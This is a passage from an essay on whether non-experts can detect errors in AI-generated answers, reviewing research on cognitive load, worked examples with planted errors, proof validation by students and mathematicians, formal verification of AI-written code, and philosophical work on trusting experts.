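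A newer experiment did measure working memory, but on a different task. Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026), in *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, gave 38 master's students written requirements for two video games and asked them to find violations of a list of quality rules, once from the text alone and once with a diagram as well. Working-memory capacity by itself had no significant effect on their accuracy (p = 0.69). Students who scored high on both working memory and mental rotation did somewhat worse when they had the diagram (p = 0.077), the only effect that Broccia and colleagues treat as significant, at a lenient threshold.

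The study combined local and non-local errors in one score, so this result doesn't clearly contradict the prediction. Some of the rules, such as that requirements must be consistent with one another, call for comparing separated parts, while others, such as that a requirement must be clear, mostly don't. In the earlier experiment, too, the relation with working memory almost disappeared when Baum and colleagues counted all the defects together. A repeat of the test would have to score the two kinds of error separately and include many more than 45 people to measure the difference with any precision.

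### Screens and notes

Like all of these reviewers, a person checking an AI answer can look at the material again whenever she likes. She can also make notes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people solving problems will "of course" write down many of their steps to reduce the load on working memory.

For the car problem, a short note beside each line would be enough. If the checker writes "17 = final speed" beside the first line and "17 = average speed" beside the second, she can see the conflict on the page and no longer has to remember the first meaning while she works out the second. Someone who did this for every quantity in a forty-line calculation could find errors of this kind with an ordinary working memory, though it would take her a while.

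This weakens the claim that non-experts can't check complex answers because their working memory is too small. At most, that limit stops them from checking an answer in a single read-through. But outside memory doesn't fully solve the problem. Baum's reviewers could scroll and search through the code as much as they wanted, and some searched heavily, yet memory scores were still related to finding delocalized defects. One plausible reason is that a person has to suspect a connection before she looks for it. Notes can also fail if, for example, a checker writes down the value 17 but not what it stands for.

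Chen and colleagues make a related point, that solvers can't know whether their steps are on the right route until they reach the goal. By contrast, they say, a novice studying a worked solution can process as few elements at a time as she wishes and ignore the rest. That freedom is useful to a student who can trust the solution, but it is a risk for a checker, because ignoring the rest is how somebody approves both lines about the car, perhaps without feeling any strain. Premise 4 of the argument, that a non-expert checking a complex solution has more to hold in mind than she can handle, is therefore true only of someone who tries to relate all the parts at once. Others read line by line, which keeps their load low but makes them miss the error.

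### How far to trust the count

The count of elements is an estimate, as Chen and colleagues say, because it depends on what the reader already has in long-term memory. Nobody can measure that precisely, so a teacher or researcher has to judge it from tests or from knowing the students. Chen and colleagues add that small differences in the count are unlikely to show up in experiments, so most experiments compare materials whose counts are very far apart. On this view, a difference between 28 and 1 is informative, but the difference between four and six in the car problem is too small to be, and a different analyst might have counted that problem differently.

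Their examples follow more than one counting rule. For 3x = 9, they count the written symbols in all three lines of the solution and get 15. The same rule would give 16 for a/b = c, but there they also count steps such as cancelling, and get 28. In *Using Element Interactivity to Measure the Complexity of Learning Tasks*, a blog post about the paper, Chen (2023) counts only the symbols in the question, so x + 3 = 6 has five elements. None of these rules is absurd, but the load of checking a/b = c can't depend on which rule the analyst picks.

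The method is even less reliable for ordinary prose, the form much AI advice takes. Chen and colleagues count at least 16 interacting elements in a paragraph about Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic condition. Many of these are separate symptoms, such as a lack of expressive speech and difficulties with movement. A reader can understand or look up one symptom without considering the others, just as she can with sodium and chlorine, so it isn't clear why they count as interacting. Someone checking such a paragraph might have to hold all 16 elements in mind at once, or might be able to check them easily one by one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that work on the count has mostly concerned well-structured tasks such as mathematics, and less often explanatory text.

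With so much freedom in counting, researchers can easily explain any missed error afterwards by finding enough elements in it. To test the theory, they would have to count the elements before anyone starts checking, and separately assess what the checkers know. Baum and colleagues avoided some of the difficulty by sorting errors instead of counting elements. Two of them independently decided which defects were delocalized and then compared their answers. This method is cruder, since it treats two parts on the same screen like two parts hundreds of lines apart, but nobody has to decide whether cancelling a b involves one element or seven.

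## An AI answer as a worked example that may be wrong

Beginners usually learn more from studying finished solutions than from solving the same problems themselves. Cognitive load theorists call this the worked example effect, and they explain it partly by the fact that a student who can trust a solution can take it in one piece at a time. An AI answer looks like a worked example, with the problem followed by the steps. But its reader may be the first person to check it, whereas somebody has normally checked a textbook solution already.

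### Learning from a solution that is right

Sweller and Graham Cooper demonstrated the worked-example effect with algebra in 1985. Their explanation follows from Sweller's account of means-ends analysis. A worked example supplies the steps that a solver would otherwise have to search for, so a student can use her working memory to understand why each step follows and what kind of problem it suits.

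*The influence of the order and congruency* (2022) cites a meta-analysis in which studying worked examples had an average benefit of 0.57 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average student who studied examples would beat about 72% of those who only solved problems. One objection is that the students solving problems had no help, so the comparison favoured the examples. In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues therefore compared two versions of a computer tutor that supports students while they solve problems, one of which also included worked examples. In their first experiment, the students with examples acquired about the same procedural skill in less time.

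The benefit of worked examples shrinks as students learn more. Kalyuga and colleagues found that examples worked better early in training and solving problems worked better later, a pattern known as the expertise reversal effect. A student who already has the schema gains little from reading steps she could have produced, and needs practice in producing them. In 1998 Sweller and his co-authors suggested another reason, which is that students may read examples superficially because they can get through them without taking part. Students who do this learn less, but the problem is more serious for someone checking an AI answer because skimming leaves it unchecked.

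The experiments on expertise reversal measured what students learned, so they do not settle whether AI systems should give novices full workings and experts only the result. An expert who wants to check an answer may need the workings even if she would learn nothing from them.

### When the solution may be wrong

Suppose an AI system adds 1/4 and 1/8 and gets 2/8. *Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) lists this mistake, adding the top numbers and keeping the larger bottom number, among people's common errors with fractions. A pupil who found this line in a textbook would try to make sense of it and might learn a false rule, whereas someone checking the AI's answer has to ask whether the rule is true.

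Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues list what a student must do to learn from a wrong solution: retrieve the correct steps and hold them in mind, find the wrong step, explain why it is wrong, and correct it. They infer from this list that the task loads working memory, but they did not measure the load. Someone who only wants to know whether an AI answer is right can skip the explanation and the correction. But the checker's task is harder in another way. The student knows that the solution contains a mistake and can stop once she finds it, whereas the checker may have to test every step to find out that an answer is right.

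A non-expert can read an AI answer in two main ways. If she treats it as a worked example and trusts each step while she thinks about the next, her cognitive load stays low but she checks nothing. If she tests each step and its links to the others, she needs to know the correct procedure or work it out as she goes, which puts a high load on a non-expert.

Sometimes a person can check an answer without following the steps. Two eighths is a quarter, so the AI system's total is no bigger than the quarter it started with and must be wrong. Similarly, a person can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. These tests avoid most of the load, but a person needs some knowledge to think of them, and there is often no such test for a proof or a recommended treatment.

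### Examples with planted errors

Education researchers put errors in worked examples to help students learn, so most of their studies test what students can do afterwards. A student can do well on these tests without having found any errors herself, for instance if her teacher pointed them out. The results therefore apply only indirectly to checking.

In 2007 Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl asked university students to explain correct and incorrect worked examples in probability. Students with more prior knowledge learned more from a mixture of the two than from correct examples alone, while those with less did better with only correct examples. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues report that the students with less knowledge learned from the incorrect examples only when the errors were highlighted.

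That last result is the most relevant to checking. Highlighting an error shows a student where to look but teaches her little about probability. If the weaker students learned something with highlighting and nothing without it, part of their trouble was probably in finding the error. But this is an inference from learning scores, and it doesn't show why they failed to find it.

In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021) scored error detection directly. They gave 128 novice students programming examples with syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. A syntactic error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the rules of the programming language. A semantic error makes the code do the wrong thing, although the computer can still read it. The students found and corrected the syntactic errors fairly accurately, and those who did so learned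 more, but they rarely detected the semantic errors.

Beege and colleagues also measured mental load and found that semantic errors did not affect it. If the students had struggled with these errors until they ran out of working memory, their load should have gone up. A simpler explanation is that they didn't notice the errors and so spent no effort on them. Or the code may already have been so demanding that a further difficulty made no difference. In either case, the result is worrying for novices who check AI-generated code, because the computer will reject most code with syntactic errors, and the errors left in a program that runs are mainly of the kind these students missed.

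Errors can raise load in other settings. In *Self-Regulated Learning with Case-Based Worked Examples* (Kopp, Stark and colleagues, 2009), 61 medical students learned diagnosis, 30 from examples that contained errors and 31 from correct ones. On a questionnaire, the students with the erroneous examples reported significantly higher cognitive load and felt they had learned less. They scored somewhat better on diagnostic knowledge, but the difference was not significant. The result supports the idea that dealing with errors is demanding, but it doesn't show that the demand makes people miss errors, since the test measured diagnostic knowledge rather than error detection.

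*Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023) reports a contrasting result from 2016, when Barbieri and Julie Booth found that incorrect examples were particularly helpful to algebra students with low prior knowledge. They suggested that the examples drew attention to the parts of a problem that might be wrong. If so, the finding fits Große and Renkl's, because the weaker students again had help locating the error.

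The 2016 comparison also has a weakness, which *The influence of the order and congruency* points out. Barbieri and Booth compared students who had incorrect examples with a combined group who either had correct examples or only solved problems. Weaker students may therefore have gained because incorrect examples are better than correct ones, or only because they are better than no examples. Heemsoth and Heinze found the reverse pattern among sixth-grade pupils learning fractions, but only when they compared the pupils with the lowest and highest prior knowledge. The interaction wasn't significant across the whole range.

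*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers and found that incorrect examples improved learning only slightly on average, by about 0.14 standard deviations, compared with correct examples or problem solving. Students gained more when the materials explained the error or prompted them to explain it. A person reading an AI answer normally gets neither an explanation nor a prompt, because nobody has identified the mistake beforehand.

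Two results concern judgement more directly. Adams and colleagues taught sixth-grade pupils about decimals, and those who worked with incorrect examples were later better at judging whether their own test answers were right. In *The influence of the order and congruency*, 83 university students learned a set of arithmetic methods from one correct and one incorrect example. Those who saw the incorrect example first assessed their own performance more accurately, but this order increased their mental load and they learned no more overall. Perhaps seeing errors makes people judge more carefully, but both studies measured how well students judged their own work.

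### Students judging proofs

Research on mathematical proofs comes closer to the checker's task, because participants have to judge whether an argument is valid. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were taking a first course in writing proofs. Each read four short arguments by earlier students, only one of which was a proof. All four were meant to show that if the square of a positive whole number n is a multiple of 3, then n is too.

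The most instructive of the other arguments begins correctly by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3. Its next line states that n = 3m for some whole number m, and the rest derives n² = 9m² = 3(3m²), which is a multiple of 3. But "n = 3m" means that n is a multiple of 3, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. It has instead shown the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3 then n² is too. The algebra after "n = 3m" is correct, so someone who checks only the calculations will find nothing wrong.

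At first, only two of the eight students rejected this argument, while four accepted it and two were unsure. Five initially accepted the genuine proof, and nobody rejected it. Over all four arguments, 46% of the first judgements were right, 25% wrong and 28% unsure. Selden and Selden describe this as no better than chance, which is a little harsh, since 15 of the 23 definite verdicts were right. But only one of the four arguments was a genuine proof, so a student who rejected them all would have been right three times out of four.

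The students could take as long as they liked and then reread all four arguments. The interviewer, who also taught their course, asked questions and explained some conventions but never revealed which arguments were proofs. By the end, 81% of the judgements were right. The number of unsure judgements fell from nine to zero, partly because the interviewer no longer accepted "unsure" as an answer, while the number of wrong ones fell only from eight to six. More thought seems to have settled students' doubts more than it corrected their mistakes, though with only eight students the evidence is weak.

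Most of the errors the students found were local, such as a badly chosen symbol. Only two students pointed out that the argument above proved the converse, and they were the two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview. Producing a proof may have given them something to compare the argument with, or they may have been better at mathematics. Solving first also misled one of them, who misread another argument because she thought she saw her own earlier false start in it.

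The other students often judged an argument by whether it made sense to them. The one student who still accepted the converse argument at the end wrote that it was "the easiest for me to understand". Selden and Selden note that students had reasonably assumed proofs from teachers and textbooks were correct, and had little practice in checking them. A feeling of understanding is a reasonable guide when every example is right, but it can mislead when some are wrong. Overload is an unlikely explanation for this student's mistake, because she found the argument easy. Selden and Selden didn't measure load, so we don't know how hard the students found the other arguments.

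Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), gave the same four arguments and two new ones to 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians at a British university.

| Argument | Main flaw | Students who accepted it (of 18) | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many errors | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | Proves the converse | 11 | 0 |
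| 6 | Relies on a false general claim | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | None, according to Selden and Selden | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | Gives no reason for its key step | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | Disputed | 11 | 6 |

The first three rows show the arguments with clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected them every time, and the students 48% of the time. Greater strictness alone probably doesn't explain this gap, because in the other rows the mathematicians rejected argument 2 about as often as the students did (42% against 39%) and were less likely than the students to reject argument 3.

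The mathematicians also disagreed with one another about the arguments in the remaining rows, which makes expert accuracy harder to define. Some objections were about style, and others about which facts an argument may take for granted. Inglis and Alcock therefore do not count "correct" answers on the disputed arguments, and the false-alarm rates depend on whether argument 2 should count as valid. The experts' advantage is clear only for arguments that are definitely wrong.

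This is good evidence that non-experts miss errors that experts catch, at least in short proofs. The gap is probably larger for laypeople, since the students had done well in mathematics at school and had taken two semesters of proof-based courses. But people wrote the flawed arguments, and an AI system may make different kinds of mistakes.

### Where novices and experts look

Inglis and Alcock also recorded the students' and mathematicians' eye movements. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how long they took, so the students weren't simply rushing. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, against 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about the same number of seconds on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the surrounding words, which contain most of the logic.

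The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students, 79 times per argument compared with 53. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from another, which researchers call a warrant. To test this, Inglis and Alcock sorted the steps of argument 6 into those that needed a warrant and those that didn't, and counted how often readers went from a line to the one before it and back. On average, each mathematician made about 15 more of these return trips on the steps that needed a warrant than on the steps that didn't. For the students, the difference was five.

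The students seem to have had some sense of where a reason was missing, but did less to find it. They might have done less because they couldn't hold both lines and a possible reason in mind, because they didn't know what a good reason would look like, or because they saw no need. The eye movements are compatible with all three explanations, but they do suggest that the students' problem was comparing lines too little, rather than too much, as one might picture an overloaded checker doing.

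The study's closest proxy for load is how long the eye rests on one spot, since longer pauses tend to go with more mental effort. On formulae, the students' pauses averaged 433 milliseconds and the mathematicians' 343, which fits the idea that formulae are harder for people without the schemas. But if difficulty alone explained where the students looked, they should also have spent more total time on the formulae than the mathematicians, and both groups spent about the same.

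Argument 6 shows that a reader also needs to think of checking a claim by trying a few numbers. Its flaw is the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does so too. The number 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. A reader can find this counterexample without remembering anything else in the argument, but eight of the 18 students accepted the argument anyway.

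Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked readers either to check a proof or to learn from it, and found negligible differences in their eye movements. Mathematical readers may always check a little, or novices asked to check may still read as they would read a textbook. Eye movements can't tell us which, since two people can look at the same line with different questions in mind. But the result gives little reason to hope that asking people to check will by itself change how they read.

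### Judging AI answers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed a language model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. All ten found answers that were at least partly wrong, and several found mistakes about basic scientific principles. Five were concerned that plausible but incorrect statements would mislead non-experts. This is an informed prediction, and testing it would require giving such answers to non-experts.

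*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* did something close to this with 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and technology. The 15 questions came from a test of critical thinking that employers use. For example, one asked whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. GPT-5 supplied an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for each question, and the researchers made seven of the 15 answers wrong. Their statistical model gives these estimates of how often participants rejected an answer:

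| Length of the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

With short answers, participants rejected right ones about as often as wrong ones, so their verdicts gave almost no information about whether an answer was right. They did better with medium answers but still missed nearly half of the errors. The differences between lengths are uncertain because there were only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length, and some may just have been easier to catch.

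The researchers planted errors by changing only the conclusion, so the reasoning in a wrong answer supported one verdict and the conclusion stated another. A reader could catch the error by comparing the last line with the reasoning above it. The questions required no specialist knowledge, so a lack of domain schemas is unlikely to explain the missed errors. A heavy load on working memory also seems unlikely, because the longest answer had 150 words, although nobody measured the load. Participants may not have looked for a mismatch between the reasoning and the conclusion, or may have trusted one and ignored the other.

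Readers may also judge an answer by features that have little to do with its correctness. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. They were a small, specialised group from one institution, so the general public might behave differently. Similarly, Selden and Selden saw students concentrate on the notation and calculations in proofs. An AI system can get all of these features right and still give a wrong answer.

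None of these studies had novices and experts check the same AI answers, as Inglis and Alcock did with proofs. Testing the argument about cognitive load in medicine, programming or mathematics would require both groups, answers known to be right or wrong, and a measure of load during checking. Without the experts, a low detection rate might only mean that the errors were subtle.

Experts can also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates videos of teaching. In one test, experts reviewed the system's ratings after researchers had planted errors in some of them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. These figures aren't comparable with those for the professionals, because judging a lesson is a different task with less clear-cut answers. But they show that expertise in a field doesn't guarantee the perfect record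 that the mathematicians had with three flawed proofs.

The experts in that test had also rated the videos themselves, and could revise their ratings after seeing the system's. They revised 21% of their ratings when the system's contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct, so they often disagreed with a wrong rating without changing their own. This is sensible for someone who has already made an independent judgement. A non-expert who doubts an AI answer usually has no judgement of her own to keep, so she has to decide what to do about the doubt.

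## Overload or missing knowledge

When a non-expert doubts an AI-generated answer and can't settle the doubt herself, what she should do depends on why she can't. Cognitive load theory suggests that the answer has more interacting parts than her working memory can handle. But she may also lack a single fact she needs to spot the error, and more working memory wouldn't help with that.

Suppose someone asks an AI system how fast a stone is falling three seconds after it is dropped from a cliff, ignoring air resistance. The system replies that gravity adds 8.9 m/s every second, so the speed is 3 × 8.9 = 26.7 m/s. The multiplication is right, but gravity adds about 9.8 m/s every second, so the speed should be about 29.4 m/s. A reader who knows this value can see the mistake immediately, but one who doesn't could reread the answer many times without finding it, because nothing else in the text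 conflicts with 8.9.

This error puts almost no load on working memory, so overload can't explain why a non-expert misses it. Yet an expert would have caught it, so the argument's conclusion still holds. Finding that non-experts miss more errors than experts, as students do with flawed proofs, therefore doesn't show that load is the reason. Many errors probably involve both overload and missing knowledge. In the car problem, the checker had to compare two lines and also know that the first works only for a final speed.

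### Two kinds of help

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would help. An overloaded checker should do better if she has more time, makes notes or gets the solution in smaller steps. These changes won't supply a fact that a checker doesn't know, such as the value of gravitational acceleration. A sheet of relevant facts will, but it should do little for a checker who already knows the facts and can't keep track of them all. It could hinder her by giving her more to read.

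An experiment could cross the two kinds of help. Researchers would ask non-experts to check AI answers and assign them at random to four groups, which would get load relief, a fact sheet, both or neither. The predictions depend on the type of error:

| Type of error | Load relief alone | Fact sheet alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong fact that the checker doesn't know | No help | Large help | Large help |
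| A conflict between separated parts, when she knows the facts | Large help | No help | Large help |
| A conflict that she can see only with a fact she lacks | Some help at most | Some help at most | Large help |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Suppose 40% of checkers know the relevant fact, 50% can keep the separated parts in mind, and the two abilities are unrelated. Then only the 20% who do both will find the error. Eliminating overload would raise this to 40%, giving everyone the fact would raise it to 50%, and doing both would raise it to 100%. So even if notes doubled the number of errors people found, missing knowledge could still be the bigger problem.

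The fact sheet should include many facts that the answers get right as well as those they get wrong, because listing only the latter would point straight to the errors. The groups without it should get an equally long sheet of irrelevant facts, so that everyone has the same amount to read. Extra time would count as load relief only if participants couldn't use it to look things up. The researchers would also have to test participants' knowledge beforehand and include some correct answers to count false alarms.

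Studies that change only one kind of help can't settle whether the problem is overload or missing knowledge. Baum and colleagues reordered code to keep related parts together, which is a form of load relief, but they gave no group extra knowledge. Highlighting the errors, which seems to have helped the weaker students in Große and Renkl's research, mixes the two kinds of help because it saves a student the search and also tells her that the highlighted step is wrong.

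### The theory's reply

A cognitive load theorist could reply that the objection separates knowing a fact from having a lower load, which normally go together. A schema for falling objects contains both the value 9.8 and the procedure for using it, so it supplies the missing fact and also reduces the load. The abstract of Sweller's 1988 paper describes domain-specific knowledge, in the form of schemas, as the main factor that distinguishes experts from novices in problem solving, and Sweller never claimed that experts have larger working memories.

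The reply preserves the prediction that non-experts will miss errors that experts catch, and it explains why a fact sheet may not be enough. Someone given 200 facts still has to find the one that matters and relate it to the answer, while an expert does this without noticing. If that is right, fact sheets should help most with short answers and less as answers grow more complex, which the crossed experiment could test.

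But the reply doesn't explain why somebody missed a particular error. A schoolchild who has memorised 9.8 and knows no other mechanics would catch the mistake about gravity because they know the fact, not because their load is lighter. If theorists count every missing fact as a missing schema, then any error that a non-expert misses will fit the theory. Sweller abandoned germane load as a separate quantity partly because it, too, could explain every result. The difference between overload and missing knowledge also matters in practice, because the theory recommends better layout and smaller steps to reduce load, and these don't help a reader spot a wrong constant if they don't know the right one.

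### Checks that need no understanding

Neither overload nor missing knowledge matters much when a person can test an answer without following how anyone arrived at it. At school, people learn to do this by substituting a solution back into an equation. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a much more advanced example, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that came out of work with the AI model Claude Fable.

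The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, inputs close enough together give different outputs, so the map can be undone locally. According to the conjecture, the map can then be undone everywhere. A counterexample would be a map whose determinant is never zero but which gives the same output for two different inputs.

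The mathematician Terence Tao wrote out the new map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. It takes three numbers x, y and z and returns three. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different inputs all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The formula for the last of the three output numbers is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, and anyone can check that it comes to 0 each time:

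| Input (x, y, z) | 2x − 3x²y − x³z |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The other two formulas are longer, but a person can work through them a few numbers at a time and write down each result. Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was far harder, because as many as 1,329 coefficients in the determinant have to vanish, and Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians could be certain of the counterexample before they had a geometric explanation for it, and Tao still has no fully satisfactory reason why one step of that explanation works.

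Computers can do the calculation too. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

Asking an AI system was a less reliable way to find out than doing the arithmetic, which gives the right result whether or not the person or machine doing it has heard the news. A couple of days after the discovery, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, described asking Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one, presumably because the discovery was more recent than its training data.

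A layperson can't do the whole check unaided, since computing the determinant takes some calculus. She also has to know that a determinant of −2 and a repeated output together refute the conjecture. But this is much less than she would need to know to find the map or explain it.

For software, the simplest equivalent is to run the program. Someone who has asked for a program to split restaurant bills can try it on a bill she has already divided by hand, without reading any code. But the program may still fail on other bills. A mathematical proof about the program can cover every possible input, and she doesn't have to read the proof if a machine can check it.

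A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and make the model try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a proof of the theorem in the programming language Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took people months to verify. Nobody could check 13 million lines by reading them, but a proof checker makes that unnecessary.

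### Was it the right thing to prove?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the one that matters. This is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because most people can understand the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The purpose of a computer program is usually much harder to state.

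Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years of work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

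That is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. But a library for reading dates could satisfy the same property and still return the wrong day every time, unless one of its internal checks happened to cover the day. A non-expert who hears only that the library is "formally verified" could easily think its dates are right.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three ways that proofs about AI-written code can fail. The checker may reject the proof. It may accept a proof that has no connection to the specification, the formal description of what the program should do. Or the proof may be connected to a specification that doesn't capture what people wanted. In an extreme case, the specification is true for every input, so every program satisfies it and a valid proof shows nothing about whether the program is correct. An automatic screen can catch many proofs with no connection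 to the specification, but the one that *Verified but Vacuous* proposes doesn't catch a specification that is always true.

Real mistakes in specifications can be much less obvious. In one example from *VERINA* (2025), a test of how well language models write verifiable code, a model required a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct items in a list, when it should also have allowed the two to be equal. For the list 3, 3, 7, which has two distinct items, the specification wrongly rules out k = 2. The error is a single "<" where "≤" belongs, so spotting it takes about as little working memory as spotting 8.9. The person who asked for the program may know that k = 2 should be allowed and still miss the mistake because she can't read the notation. A plain English version would help her if somebody could guarantee that it matched the formal specification.

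A proof also covers only part of the system that a person uses. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with unusual inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that the program needs to run. According to the overall result quoted by Mason (2026) in a post with the same title, the verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, and both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered. A user would have needed to know which parts of the system the proofs did not cover.

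Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that a formal language may be unable to express the property someone cares about. This problem is severe for legal and medical advice, because nobody has a complete formal description of good advice.

### Judging the source

A person who can neither assess an answer nor test it can still ask whether its source deserves her trust. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that doing this is often rational. He imagines a layperson B who believes something because an expert A believes it. B hasn't done the research, couldn't do it, can't assess A's evidence and might not even understand it. Hardwig thinks B's belief can still be rational, provided that B has good reasons to think A has good reasons for believing it.

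Hardwig argues that the alternative would be absurd. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct without having the evidence for either, and everybody has countless such beliefs. If they were all irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more. Hardwig attributes our dependence to both of the limits at issue here, since "intellect is too small and life too short" and much of the evidence requires long training. But most of his argument is about training and talent, and more working memory would not give B either.

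Hardwig goes further and says that a layperson who tries to think for herself will often do worse. For example, a patient shouldn't diagnose herself, even after reading up on the illness. On this view, a non-expert may be wrong to check an AI answer line by line at all.

This doesn't mean she should simply defer to the AI system. According to Hardwig, a layperson needs good reasons to believe that an expert has done the necessary research, and a finished answer may give little sign of whether the system did any. Claude contradicted Cook about the counterexample and only then offered to look into it. Hardwig also concedes that laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks. They can ask other experts, but then they depend on those experts instead.

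Alvin Goldman, also a philosopher, is more hopeful in *Experts* (2001) about a novice's chances of choosing well between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice can't easily judge their arguments directly, because they contain what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't assess. The value of gravity is esoteric to someone who has never learned it. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply is a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters can give one without knowing the subject. AI systems write fluently about almost everything, so a non-expert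 has even more reason to discount their fluency.

Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. The strength of one expert's support is the ratio

probability that she believes the claim if it is true ÷ probability that she believes it if it is false

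For example, if an expert would believe the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 4. Someone who began 50% confident should move to 80%. A second, fully independent expert with the same record multiplies the ratio by 4, to 16, and confidence should rise to about 94%. But if the second expert always copies the first, she agrees with the first whether or not the claim is true, so her agreement multiplies the ratio by 1 and confidence should stay at 80%. A second AI system that makes the same mistakes as the first adds little evidence for the same reason.

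Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, but it is unclear how a novice who can't tell whether an expert's new answer is right could tell whether the old ones were. He answers that some statements become easier to assess with time. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Somebody who predicts many eclipses correctly must know something that most people don't. A calculation like the one for the Jacobian counterexample similarly makes a claim easier to assess, and nobody has to wait for an event to check it.

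A track record shows how often a source is right, but not whether this particular AI answer contains an 8.9. It also comes from questions whose answers people could eventually check, and a system may do worse on questions they can't check. Some philosophers doubt that novices can solve Goldman's problem at all. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling the disputed issue themselves, but proposes giving up the problem instead of looking for better ways to rank the experts.

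### Having an expert check first

A non-expert can also rely on an AI answer that a human expert has already checked. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied this arrangement in a first-year economics course at a British university. The course had two halves, microeconomics and macroeconomics, and one exam with 50 marks for each. In 2024/25 the lecturer made podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides for the second half only, using Google's NotebookLM, which generates material from documents the user uploads. A tutor the students knew checked all the material and corrected it where necessary, and the students saw the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The year before, neither half had such materials. Each year had 85 students.

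| Average mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Second half (checked AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

Dang and Nguyen estimate the benefit as the difference between the two changes, which is 2.34 marks (p = 0.045). This assumes that without the materials, marks in the second half would have fallen as much as those in the first. Most of the estimate comes from the fall in the first half, not from a rise in the second. The estimate also depends on a few students, since removing the three lowest-scoring ones from the earlier year reduces it to 1.88 marks (p = 0.099).

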